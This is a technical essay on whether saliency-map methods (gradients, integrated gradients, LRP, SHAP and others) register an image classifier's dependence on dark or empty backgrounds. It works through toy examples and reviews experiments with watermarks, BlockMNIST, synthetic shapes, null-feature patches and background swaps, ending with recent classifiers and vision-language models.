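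In a larger network, the two mechanisms can give different results if one fills the gap with an even grey, which is neither black nor shaped like a stroke. If the score for "four" stays the same, the network probably relies on the absence of a stroke. If the score falls, the network may rely on the darkness itself. The output depends on the gap in either case, so the objection affects how to explain the gap's saliency score more than whether the gap should have one.

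### The empty pixels or the silent detector?

If using a region means that different values there would change the output, then a network that relies on an absence uses the empty pixels themselves, not only the fact that a detector did not activate over them. This dependence is within the data, so a saliency score of zero for those pixels is wrong.

If the score is supposed to divide up the activations that produced the output, zero is defensible. The silent detector outputs 0, so it contributes nothing to the next layer, whatever its weight. The activation for "four" comes from the strokes and the biases. Under this definition the score is correct, but it doesn't show that the detector would have lowered the output if there had been a stroke.

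The gradient doesn't always show whether a network uses the empty gap as evidence, because a detector can have a threshold. Let b = ReLU(x3 − 0.5), which responds only if the gap is more than half bright. In a four, x3 is 0, so the detector's output and slope are both zero. A network that computes a − b therefore has the same output and gradient for that image as one that computes only a. Painting the gap black doesn't distinguish them either. Drawing a fully bright stroke in the gap does, provided that a doesn't respond to it, because the stroke lowers the output of a − b by 0.5 and leaves the output of a unchanged.

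An absence can also decide the class even if no neuron encodes it. Suppose the score for "four" is always 2 and the score for "nine" is 1 + 2·x3. The score for "nine" is 1 when there is a dark gap (x3 = 0), so the answer is "four", but a stroke (x3 = 1) raises it to 3 and changes the answer to "nine". The score for "four" doesn't depend on x3, so a map of that score correctly gives the gap zero. A map of the difference between the two scores, 1 − 2·x3, would show that the gap decides the answer.

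Empty pixels are also hard to score because several things can be missing from the same place. In the green-pixel experiment, each filter covers a single pixel and there are no biases, so every pixel contributes separately to the output and a black pixel contributes 0. A green pixel contributes −0.33 to the output for "no green", and each of the roughly ten other coloured pixels contributes about 0.022. If the coloured pixels are equally likely to appear anywhere, a dataset reference gives the black background about 0.16 for the missing green pixel and about −0.22 for the missing red and blue pixels, which would have raised the output. The whole background scores about −0.05, spread over some 1,000 pixels, so the map would show it as nearly irrelevant and slightly against "no green", even though the absence of green defines the class.

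## Do saliency scores track background use where the truth is known?

In the green-pixel experiment, the correct map was easy to work out because the network had only one way to tell the classes apart. Other researchers have built larger experiments on the same idea. They choose what the training images contain, check that the network has learned to rely on it, and then look at the saliency maps.

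A map can fail such a check by giving a high score to a region that the output doesn't depend on (a false highlight) or a near-zero score to a region that it does depend on (a false zero). Most experiments of this kind test for false highlights. An experiment can catch a false zero on a background only if the network has been shown to use that background.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues come closest to this. They made three datasets from photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a pale, translucent watermark at a fixed place in the upper part of the photograph. In the second, half of each have it, so the watermark does not predict the class. In the third, no photograph has it. They trained the same kind of convolutional network on each dataset, with five random starts and five ways of splitting the data.

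The table shows how well these networks ranked dogs above cats. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Watermark in the training images | Tested on 80% / 20% | Tested on half / half | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
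| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The network in the top row loses 0.13 when the watermark stops indicating the class, because some cats with a watermark now outrank dogs without one. It therefore uses the watermark, which is dependence within the data. The network in the bottom row was trained without watermarks but also gets worse when they appear, so its output depends on them too, though only outside its training data.

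For each saliency map, Clark and colleagues divided the average size of the scores in the area the watermark covers by the average over the whole image. A value of 1 means that the area scores like any other part of the photograph. They computed this for every test photograph with and without the watermark. The five methods were integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a relative of expected gradients, here with a baseline of zeros) and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. These are the averages for cats:

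| Watermark in the training images | Watermark in the test image? | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | yes | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| 80% / 20% | no | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Half / half | yes | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Half / half | no | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| None | yes | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
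| None | no | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

Whether the watermark is visible makes a large difference in every column. Over all test images, it explains 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's score, depending on the method. Whether the network learned from the 80/20 or the half-and-half images explains only 2% to 3%.

### The photographs without a watermark

For backgrounds, the relevant rows are those without the watermark. In the 80/20 dataset, 80% of the photographs with a watermark show dogs, and 80% of those without one show cats. In log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up, the watermark counts ln 4 ≈ 1.39 towards "dog" and its absence counts 1.39 towards "cat", so the two are equally informative. A model that depends on the watermark's presence also depends on its absence, because adding the watermark to a photograph has the same effect as removing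 it, with the sign reversed.

A map that tracked this use would give the area a score of similar size in both cases. Integrated gradients gave it 1.89 with the watermark and 1.11 without. The network that had never seen a watermark gave the same area 1.17, so the 1.11 doesn't reflect the missing watermark even weakly. The results were much the same when the watermark's position varied from photograph to photograph, so that its absence was spread over the whole image.

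The area still scores about as much as the rest of the photograph, so this isn't quite a false zero. But the area contains ordinary fur, grass or furniture, which gets some score anyway. If the area were black in every unmarked photograph, integrated gradients with a black baseline would give it exactly zero, even if the network relied just as heavily on the absence of the mark.

Clark and colleagues conclude that a structure's visual prominence drives the scores and that what the network has learned plays a negligible part. I would put this less strongly, because in one comparison, whether the network had seen watermarks at all explains up to 33% of the variation. They also concede that novelty and informativeness may each contribute something.

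 That is the comparison between networks trained on half-and-half images and networks trained on none, with deconvolution as the method.

The high scores may also be less wrong than they look, because the output of both networks may depend on the watermark area. A network trained on the half-and-half images can use the watermark's pixels to remove its effect on the picture underneath, and the network trained without watermarks responds to them as something new. Clark and colleagues judge the methods by whether they single out features associated with the class, and by that standard the methods clearly fail. The small effect of the 80/20 training is weaker evidence that the maps don't depend on the network.

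The comparison with an edge filter is harder to dismiss. The Laplace filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. It uses no information from any network, yet its output in the watermark area was 1.79 times the image average for cats with a watermark and 1.07 times for cats without one, well within the range of the five methods. Like other edge filters, it gives zero in a flat region. If a saliency map behaves like this filter, near-zero scores in the sky may mean only that the sky is even. Edges can't fully explain the scores, though. Storing bright pixels as low numbers doesn't change the size of the filter's output, but it made Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε score the watermark area lower with the watermark than without it.

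### Darkness as evidence

In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole photographs, 15,000 of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. They converted each photograph to hue, lightness and saturation, and gave every lightness channel the same distribution, with an average of 0.5. For the confounded dataset, they darkened half of the animal photographs to an average lightness of about 0.33 and lightened half of the vehicle photographs to about 0.67.

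A network trained on these photographs reached an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 once lightness no longer indicated the class, so the network relied heavily on lightness. A dark photograph indicated an animal as reliably as a light one indicated a vehicle. But four of the five methods gave the lightness channel a larger share of the scores in lightened photographs and a smaller share in darkened ones, whether or not lightness was related to the class in training.

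For the network that relied on lightness, only deconvolution gave the channel slightly higher scores in both darkened and lightened photographs, as one would hope. The other methods scored darkness lower than brightness when both were equally useful as evidence. This is probably the paper's most direct result on dark backgrounds, although it concerns a whole channel and not a region.

Both studies used small networks with three convolutional layers and ran the saliency methods with default settings. The five methods didn't include the plain gradient or any method that uses other photographs as references. Methods that use such references can give a score to something's absence.

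The problem may extend beyond these networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sum of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are in trained classifiers. The dark corner of the four-pixel image is a simple example, because with a black baseline the scores are the same whether the corner's weight is 3, 0 or −3.

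### A patch with the same content in every image

Saliency methods can also make the opposite error and give a high score to something constant and uninformative. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same drawing of a square with diagonals in every image.

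The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blackening the null block changed almost none of the predictions. Yet the plain gradient highlighted the null block as well as the digit, in ResNet18 and in a fully connected network. Constant content therefore doesn't guarantee a low saliency score.

The null block's pixels aren't constant across the dataset, however, because the same positions contain a digit in about half of the images. In the BlockMNIST-Top variant, the digit is always on top and the null block's drawing is always below, so each pixel in the lower half has the same value in every image. The gradient on this variant highlighted the digit and left the null block dark.

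In BlockMNIST-Top, the always-black pixels were not among those with the largest slopes, even in the fully connected network, although the earlier argument was that untrained weights could put them there. On four ordinary image datasets, Shah and colleagues also found that gradients were at least ten times as large after training as before, so what remains of the starting weights may often be too faint to see. Their usual training also included weight decay, which shrinks those leftover weights.

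Shah and colleagues explain the bright null block by feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their digit. A function of ten numbers shows how this works. In each example, one of the first five numbers is 1 or −1 and all the others are 0, and the class is the sign of the nonzero number. The function

f(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

classifies every example correctly. If x3 = 1, the evidence is all in x3, but the slope is 1 for each of the first five numbers. The four empty positions get the same score as the signal, while the five positions that are always 0 get nothing. Shah and colleagues prove that an idealised network, infinitely wide and with the largest possible margin between the classes, can have the same pattern of gradients.

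These highlights are false only if the scores are meant to show where this particular example has its evidence. If x1 changed from 0 to −1, a value it has in other examples, f would fall from 1 to 0. The output therefore depends on the empty position over values that occur in the data, and the slope correctly describes the function.

The null block may be a similar case. Unchanged predictions show that the network doesn't need the block, but the class scores could still have changed. Shah and colleagues found that occlusion also highlighted the block, as did integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Occlusion directly measures changes in the class score, so the score probably did depend on the drawing.

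### Cleaner maps from robust networks

Adversarial training makes networks robust by training them on images altered, within a limit, to cause mistakes. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of robust networks highlighted only the digit, and the other methods also stopped highlighting the null block. In the example with ten numbers, a robust network highlighted only the position with the signal.

Shah and colleagues leave open why this happens, but a threshold would be enough. If an attacker can change every number by 0.35, f can fall from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which reverses the answer. A robust alternative is to ignore small values:

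g(x) = the sum over the first five numbers of ReLU(x_i − 0.35) − ReLU(−x_i − 0.35).

For x3 = 1, g is 0.65. The worst attack lowers x3 to 0.65 and the other four to −0.35, which leaves g at 0.30. The gradient is now 1 at x3 and 0 at the empty positions, which gives the cleaner map. But changing x1 to −1 still lowers g from 0.65 to 0, so the output depends on that empty position as before, and the gradient no longer shows it. If robust networks work like this, their maps have fewer unwanted highlights and more false zeros on empty backgrounds.

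BlockMNIST can't detect those false zeros, because it only tests whether the digit scores higher than the null block. Another test by the same researchers is more informative about low scores. They kept either the pixels with the largest gradients or those with the smallest, blackened the rest, and trained new networks on each version. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, keeping the smallest-gradient pixels gave better accuracy whenever less than about 40% of the image was kept. With DenseNet121 and 20% of the pixels, keeping the largest-gradient pixels gave accuracy about 5 percentage points lower than keeping the smallest-gradient ones, but about 15 points higher for a robust version of that network.

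Low-scoring pixels in ordinary photographs can therefore be more informative than high-scoring ones. This doesn't prove that the original network used the low-scoring pixels, since a new network may use information that the original didn't. The pattern of blackened pixels can also contain information about the class, as Rong and colleagues found in their own tests.

### Letters and boxes on different backgrounds

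Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, controlled the rule the network had to learn. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects at random positions on black: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4 pixels). Under a simple rule, the class is 1 if the large box is present, while a more complex rule requires both boxes. They trained networks to near-perfect accuracy on seven such rules and tested them separately on each combination of objects, which is good evidence that the networks had learned the intended rule.

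They then measured what share of the total score fell on the objects that mattered. For simple rules, most methods put an average of more than half the score on these objects, except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. For complex rules, the share dropped for every method, and integrated gradients highlighted almost every object in the image whichever rule the network followed.

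The black background probably helped gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which automatically score it zero. Zero is correct here because the background colour is unrelated to the class, but these methods would also have given zero if the colour had mattered. None of the four weaker methods multiplies by the pixel value.

When Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar replaced the black backgrounds with random coloured noise, the networks still learned the rules almost perfectly, but the worst-case share of saliency on the relevant objects fell. It fell further when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums, and no method's worst case came near one half, even for simple rules. The researchers regard the results on black backgrounds as an optimistic upper bound.

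The box's share of the total saliency can be low even when the background looks dark. The large box covers 100 of the 4,096 pixels. If the average background pixel scored one fortieth as much as the average pixel in the box, the background would look almost black on a displayed map, but its total would about equal the box's.

These results concern false highlights. The design could also have tested for false zeros. Under the rule that requires both boxes, nine of the twelve combinations of objects belong to class 0 because a box is missing. In an image with only the large box, drawing the small one in the black background would change the class. But Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar don't compute their measure for absent objects. They list no relevant object for those nine combinations, so a method isn't penalized for giving the empty background a score of zero.

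They also repeated the tests with robust networks. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad improved for simple rules, which partly confirms what Shah and colleagues found, but all methods still did worse for complex rules. The larger networks AlexNet and VGG16 showed the same trends as the small one.

### Patches designed to have no effect

All of these experiments train a network on special data. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, instead took a network already trained on ImageNet and designed the images to fit it. They started from an image of random noise and optimised one patch to raise the score for a class A. They optimised a second patch, the null feature, to raise the score for another class B while leaving the score for A unchanged. To achieve this, the search minimised, in addition to the loss for class B,

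(f_A(both patches) − f_A(first patch only))² + (f_A(null feature only) − f_A(noise only))².

If both terms are zero, adding the null feature doesn't change the score for class A, whether or not the first patch is present. The null feature should then have zero saliency in a map for class A.

They generated 1,000 such images. The table shows how much of the score each method gave to the null feature, on a relative scale where 0 is ideal. The last column comes from a different test, in which either of two patches can produce the class alone, and shows the correlation between the two patches' scores, where higher is better.

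| Method | Score on the null feature | Correlation between two sufficient patches |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.05 | −0.68 |
| GradCAM | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| IBA | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.45 | −0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | −0.13 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.22 |

Extremal perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, almost never highlighted the null feature. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, highlighted it the most, even though exact Shapley values are always zero for a feature that never changes the output. IBA did worse when Khakzar and colleagues applied it to an early layer, where its value rose to 0.32.

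Some of these highlights may describe the network accurately. The patches did have a small effect, since removing them changed the output by about 7% on average. The search also treated each patch as a unit, while most of the methods score individual pixels. If two pixels in a patch contribute +1 and −1, removing the patch changes nothing, even though the output depends on both pixels. The gradient could also differ from the search result because it measures the effect of small changes, while the search only required the output to be the same with and without the whole patch.

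The test with two sufficient patches is more relevant to false zeros. Removing either patch leaves the output almost unchanged, as with the hull and the water in the ship example. Khakzar and colleagues expected a fair method to give both patches credit. Although it was the best method at avoiding false highlights, extremal perturbation had the most negative correlation here. It searches for the smallest sufficient region, so it tends to keep one patch and give the other almost no score, even though the model could use either.

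Correlation is an imperfect measure of this. If a method scored the two patches 9 and 1 in one image, 18 and 2 in the next, and 27 and 3 in a third, the correlation would be 1, even though one patch always got only a tenth of the total score. A method can also get a high correlation by highlighting everything. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that this happens with guided backpropagation, which also scored the null feature highly.

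## How can one test whether a given network uses its background?

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the evidence in the images before training. Someone testing a classifier that is already trained can't do that, but they can edit its input images and measure how the output changes. They should first add up the background's saliency scores, because a region that looks black on a saliency map can still hold a large part of the total.

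### A dark region with a third of the total

Suppose the background takes up 80% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and each object pixel has a saliency score of 1 and each background pixel a score of 1/8. On a grey scale from 0 to 255, the object appears at 255 and the background at 32, which looks nearly black. But the background's 40,000 or so pixels have a total score of about 5,000, and the object's 10,000 or so pixels have a total of about 10,000, so about a third of all the saliency lies in the background.

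The colour scale can hide even more. Software usually assigns white to the highest score, so 20 object pixels with a score of 10 would reduce the background to a grey level of 3 while barely changing its share of the total score. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* caps its scores at the 99th percentile to prevent this. The cap works for 20 outliers, but if outliers made up 2% of the image, the cap would be 10 and the background would stay at a grey level of 3, despite holding a fifth of the total. The article also sums the scores of each pixel's three colour channels before taking the absolute value, so a sky pixel with 0.5 in blue and −0.5 in red appears black.

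Setting low saliency scores to zero removes the background altogether. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) set scores below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, to zero before comparing saliency maps with the outlines of objects. In the example above, this would leave a perfect match with the object.

The result also depends on whether the tester adds up the signed scores or their sizes. If each background score were +1/8 or −1/8 at random, the sizes would still add up to 5,000, but the signed total would typically be only about 25 in either direction. A large total of sizes can therefore come entirely from noise. A signed total near zero isn't conclusive either, because two halves of a background could push the class score strongly in opposite directions. Signed totals for smaller patches help distinguish these cases.

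To compare images with objects of different sizes, the tester has to correct for area. Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, use

foreground score = (s − p) / (1 − p),

where s is the object's share of the total saliency and p its share of the image's area. The result is 1 if all the saliency lies on the object, 0 if it is spread evenly over the image, and negative if the average background pixel scores higher than the average object pixel. In the example, s is 0.667 and p is 0.2, so the score is 0.467/0.8 = 0.58.

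Kobs and Hotho studied networks for image search, which turn each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They cut out the main object automatically, put it in front of a random stock photograph, and measured how much worse the search became. They did this for five ways of training the network.

| Images | Relative loss in search performance | Average foreground score |
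|---|---|---|
| Cars | 13–16% | 0.49–0.52 |
| Birds | 36–40% | 0.24–0.26 |
| Products on eBay | 82–89% | 0.07–0.13 |

The foreground score ranks the three datasets correctly, which is good evidence that regional totals contain useful information. But the score can be positive even when most of the saliency lies in the background. With a score of 0.1 and an object that covers 20% of the image, 72% of the saliency lies in the background. At that score, the object would have to cover more than 44% of the image to contain most of the saliency. The positive averages therefore don't support Kobs and Hotho's conclusion that even the product networks focus mostly on the object.

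### Four ways to edit or compare

Each edit should change the whole background at once, because changing one pixel at a time can fail to detect that a network checks whether most background pixels are white. The tester should record the predicted class's score and its lead over the second-highest score, because both can fall substantially without changing the prediction.

The simplest edit is to recolour the region, for example by turning an even blue sky grey. This tests dependence within the data if the dataset contains images in which that region is evenly grey. It isn't enough for each pixel to be grey in some image. For example, every pixel of the sky may be purple in at least one photograph even if no photograph has an evenly purple sky. The network's reaction to an evenly purple sky would then show dependence outside the data.

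If recolouring doesn't change the output, the network doesn't distinguish between these colours in this image. It may still react to trees or buildings in the same place. It may also rely on the region being empty, which recolouring doesn't change. Recolouring can also wrongly suggest that the network uses the sky. A grey plane loses its outline against a grey sky, so the class score may fall just because the plane is harder to see.

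Swapping backgrounds between classes tests a larger range of values that occur in the data. The tester cuts out the plane and puts it in front of the background from a photograph of another class, such as a ship. For comparison, they put the same plane in front of the background from a different plane photograph. Both images have seams and lack the original background, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of the background's class. Even if the average difference is zero, the background may help in some images and hurt in others. A seam can also affect one score more than the other, for instance if one of the new backgrounds has a very different brightness. The combination of a plane and a harbour may also be unlike anything in the training data.

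Another common control is to cut out the object and paste it back where it was. This control is weak for a flat background because there is no visible seam when the colour on both sides is the same, so the test can't show how the network would react to the seam around a new colour. The swap within a class is better for this purpose.

The tester can also repeat the saliency map with several baselines, such as black, white and a set of images from the dataset. Baselines from the dataset test whether the network depends on differences within the data, while a single-colour baseline can mix this with dependence on changes outside the data. If the background's scores add up to nearly zero with every baseline, the cause can't be that the background matches one of them. Positive and negative scores could still cancel out in the total. They could also cancel out if the maps were averaged, so it's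 better to look at each map separately.

A small background total can also be approximation error. According to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients before its scores add up to the difference in output. If the scores miss that difference by 0.1, a background total of 0.02 could be due entirely to the error.

Finally, the tester should change the object and the background together, because either alone may be enough for the network to classify the image. In the ship example, replacing the water has no effect while the hull is present, whether or not the network can use water. The useful comparison is therefore between two images without the hull, one with water and one without.

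This tests dependence within the data if both replacements occur there, but the resulting image can be odd. If replacing the background changes nothing even when the object is removed, the background isn't a backup for the object, at least for the replacements tried. The hole where the object was can distort the result. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained a network on objects cut out and placed on black backgrounds, and it still correctly classified 23% of images without an object, compared with 11% for guessing. They attribute this to the size of the removed box, which hints at the size of the object. They filled some holes with strips of the background and avoided inpainting because a model might learn to fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

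### The test on four pixels

In the four-pixel example, where f(x) = 1 + x1 + x2 − 2·x3 + 3·x4, the gap x3 and the corner x4 form the dark background of a four. With a black baseline, the background scores sum to zero, so their sum can't show whether the network uses the background.

| Edit | Resulting image | Class score | Is the image in the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | yes, a four |
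| Brighten the gap | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | yes, a nine |
| Brighten the corner | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | no |
| Brighten both | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | no |

Recolouring the whole background white lowers the score by 2 through the gap and raises it by 3 through the corner. The net increase of 1 misleadingly suggests a weak dependence in favour of "four". The edit breaks the rule about colours, because the corner is never white in the dataset. Swapping the background with that of a nine avoids this problem. It brightens only the gap and lowers the score from 3 to 1. Swapping it with that of another four changes nothing.

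Only the change in x3 shows dependence within the data, because x3 takes both values across the images, while x4 is 0 in every image. This holds even though brightening x4 has a larger effect.

Changing the strokes and the background together adds no information here. The strokes are bright in every image, so the dataset has no other values to replace them with. The function is also linear, so darkening the strokes would lower the score by 2 whatever the background, and neither can be a backup for the other.

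### Swapped and noisy backgrounds up to 2022

Xiao and colleagues ran the swap on a large scale. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and gave each object a new background from either its own class or a random one. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with a background from the same class and 76.3% of those with a background from a random class.

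The difference of 6.0 percentage points between the two swaps is their measure of how much the network relies on the background's class. Without the same-class control, the loss would have appeared to be 19.9 points. Across the networks they tested, the difference was 6.0 to 13.6 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and 12.6 to 22.0 for those trained only on the nine classes.

Other numbers from the same experiments are larger but harder to interpret. For 87.5% of the objects, a search found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst case, so it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. For about 35% of the images, a network trained on the nine classes classified the original correctly but got it wrong with a random background. Xiao and colleagues say that these images require the background to be classified correctly, but the figure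 must also include some images that were spoiled by the cutting and pasting.

Moayeri and colleagues added noise instead, either to the object or to the background. They used about 5,000 test photographs from ten classes and seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the scale from 0 to 255. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is

(B − O) / (2 × the smaller of m and 1 − m),

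where B is the accuracy with a noisy background, O the accuracy with a noisy object, and m the average of the two. If a network gets 80% right with noise in the background and 60% with noise on the object, its sensitivity is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. A negative value means that noise in the background does more harm.

Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than in the background, but this varied greatly by class. For ships, background noise often did more harm than noise on the ship. This fits the idea that networks use water to recognize ships. However, ordinary photographs don't show this kind of noise on an even sea or sky, so the test measures dependence on the background for images unlike those in the data.

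Their results for adversarially trained ResNets are relevant to near-zero scores because they indicate that a network can react strongly to a photograph's background even when its saliency map stays on the object. These networks had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity and, along with SimCLR, a network trained without labels, lost the most accuracy when the background was plain grey. Yet their GradCAM maps matched the objects' outlines well. Adversarial training had also produced cleaner maps in the BlockMNIST experiments, but there the networks needed only the digit.

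### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent image classifiers still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on black, white or noise backgrounds. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs but hardly differed between the three backgrounds. Someone who only changed a black background to white would have found almost no average effect and might have concluded that the models ignore backgrounds.

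They also placed the objects in 1,137 scenes from which they had removed the original object. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points as the object became less related to the scene. They measured relatedness by how similar the classes' weights are in the last layers of ten trained classifiers. Accuracy still fell in all 35 models when they controlled for the object's size and position and for abrupt changes at its edge. But in a minority of scenes, accuracy rose as relatedness fell, so an average over all scenes understates how much individual backgrounds matter.

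Given only the empty scenes, six representative models predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time. That is far above chance for 1,000 classes, although the inpainting may have left some traces of the object.

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and onto flat grey. The table shows how much the accuracy of 20 ImageNet classifiers on particular combinations differed from their accuracy on grey, in percentage points.

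| Object | Sky | Clouds | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −1.3 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

For aeroplanes, replacing the sky with grey slightly improves the classifiers' performance, so a removal method that uses a grey patch would tend to give the sky a small score. Replacing the sky with a building lowers performance by about 46 points. This combination is not unusual, since 37% of the aeroplane photographs in the collection Li used also show a building. How much the same classifiers appear to depend on the background therefore varies greatly with what replaces it.

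Buildings are also more cluttered than the sky, so part of the loss may come from a less visible outline. Clutter can't explain all of it, because trucks did much worse on the sea than on buildings.

Li also took unusual care to check whether seams around the pasted objects affected the results. For each classifier, Li pasted 800 objects back onto their own surroundings and excluded the classifier if its number of correct answers changed by more than 8. This check counts only the net change, so a classifier that lost ten correct answers and gained ten others would pass. On a new set of photographs, 6 of the 20 classifiers held back for the final test failed the check. For the other 14, accuracy was 50.3% when Li assigned background types to objects at random and 43.7% with the assignment that had been hardest for the first group of classifiers. Blurring the edges of the cut-outs or trimming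 them by one pixel barely changed this drop in accuracy.

More training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Li's tests, classifiers trained on data beyond the standard ImageNet collection lost less accuracy, but there were only five of them. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that DINOv2, despite its more advanced pre-training, had a larger difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds than ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model, which masks parts of the image, reduced the difference to 2.4 points.

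### Vision-language models

Models that learn from images and text show similar effects. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) repeats the nine-class test with simple classifiers trained on top of frozen image encoders. With SigLIP, which was trained on images and captions, accuracy was 96.4% on the originals, 89.4% with a background from the same class and 78.4% with one from a random class. The paper emphasises that its new encoder lost the least accuracy compared with the originals, but that loss includes accuracy lost to the pasting itself. The difference between the two swaps is nearly the same for both encoders, at 11.3 points for the new one and 11.1 for SigLIP.

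A background can also change a model's confidence. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) reports tests of two versions of CLIP and SigLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The researchers swapped land for water and, as a control, one background for another of the same type. They found that the background affects the winning class's lead over the runner-up.

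This matters if a system gives no answer when the lead is small. Sahoo and colleagues set a threshold on the lead that was meant to let the models classify 80% of the images. The models classified images of one combination of bird and background 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average. When they applied the threshold to the winning class's score instead, the shortfall was only 4 to 6 points. A test that records only that score could therefore miss much of the background's effect.

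*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that plain black or white backgrounds considerably improved recognition in models that answer in words, such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP, probably by removing distracting objects. When the researchers masked the object, however, the models could use hints from the background to recognise it. Changing the background alone would not have revealed this, and would have suggested that the models do better without it. Blurred backgrounds gave the best results overall, presumably because they removed distractions but kept some of the context.
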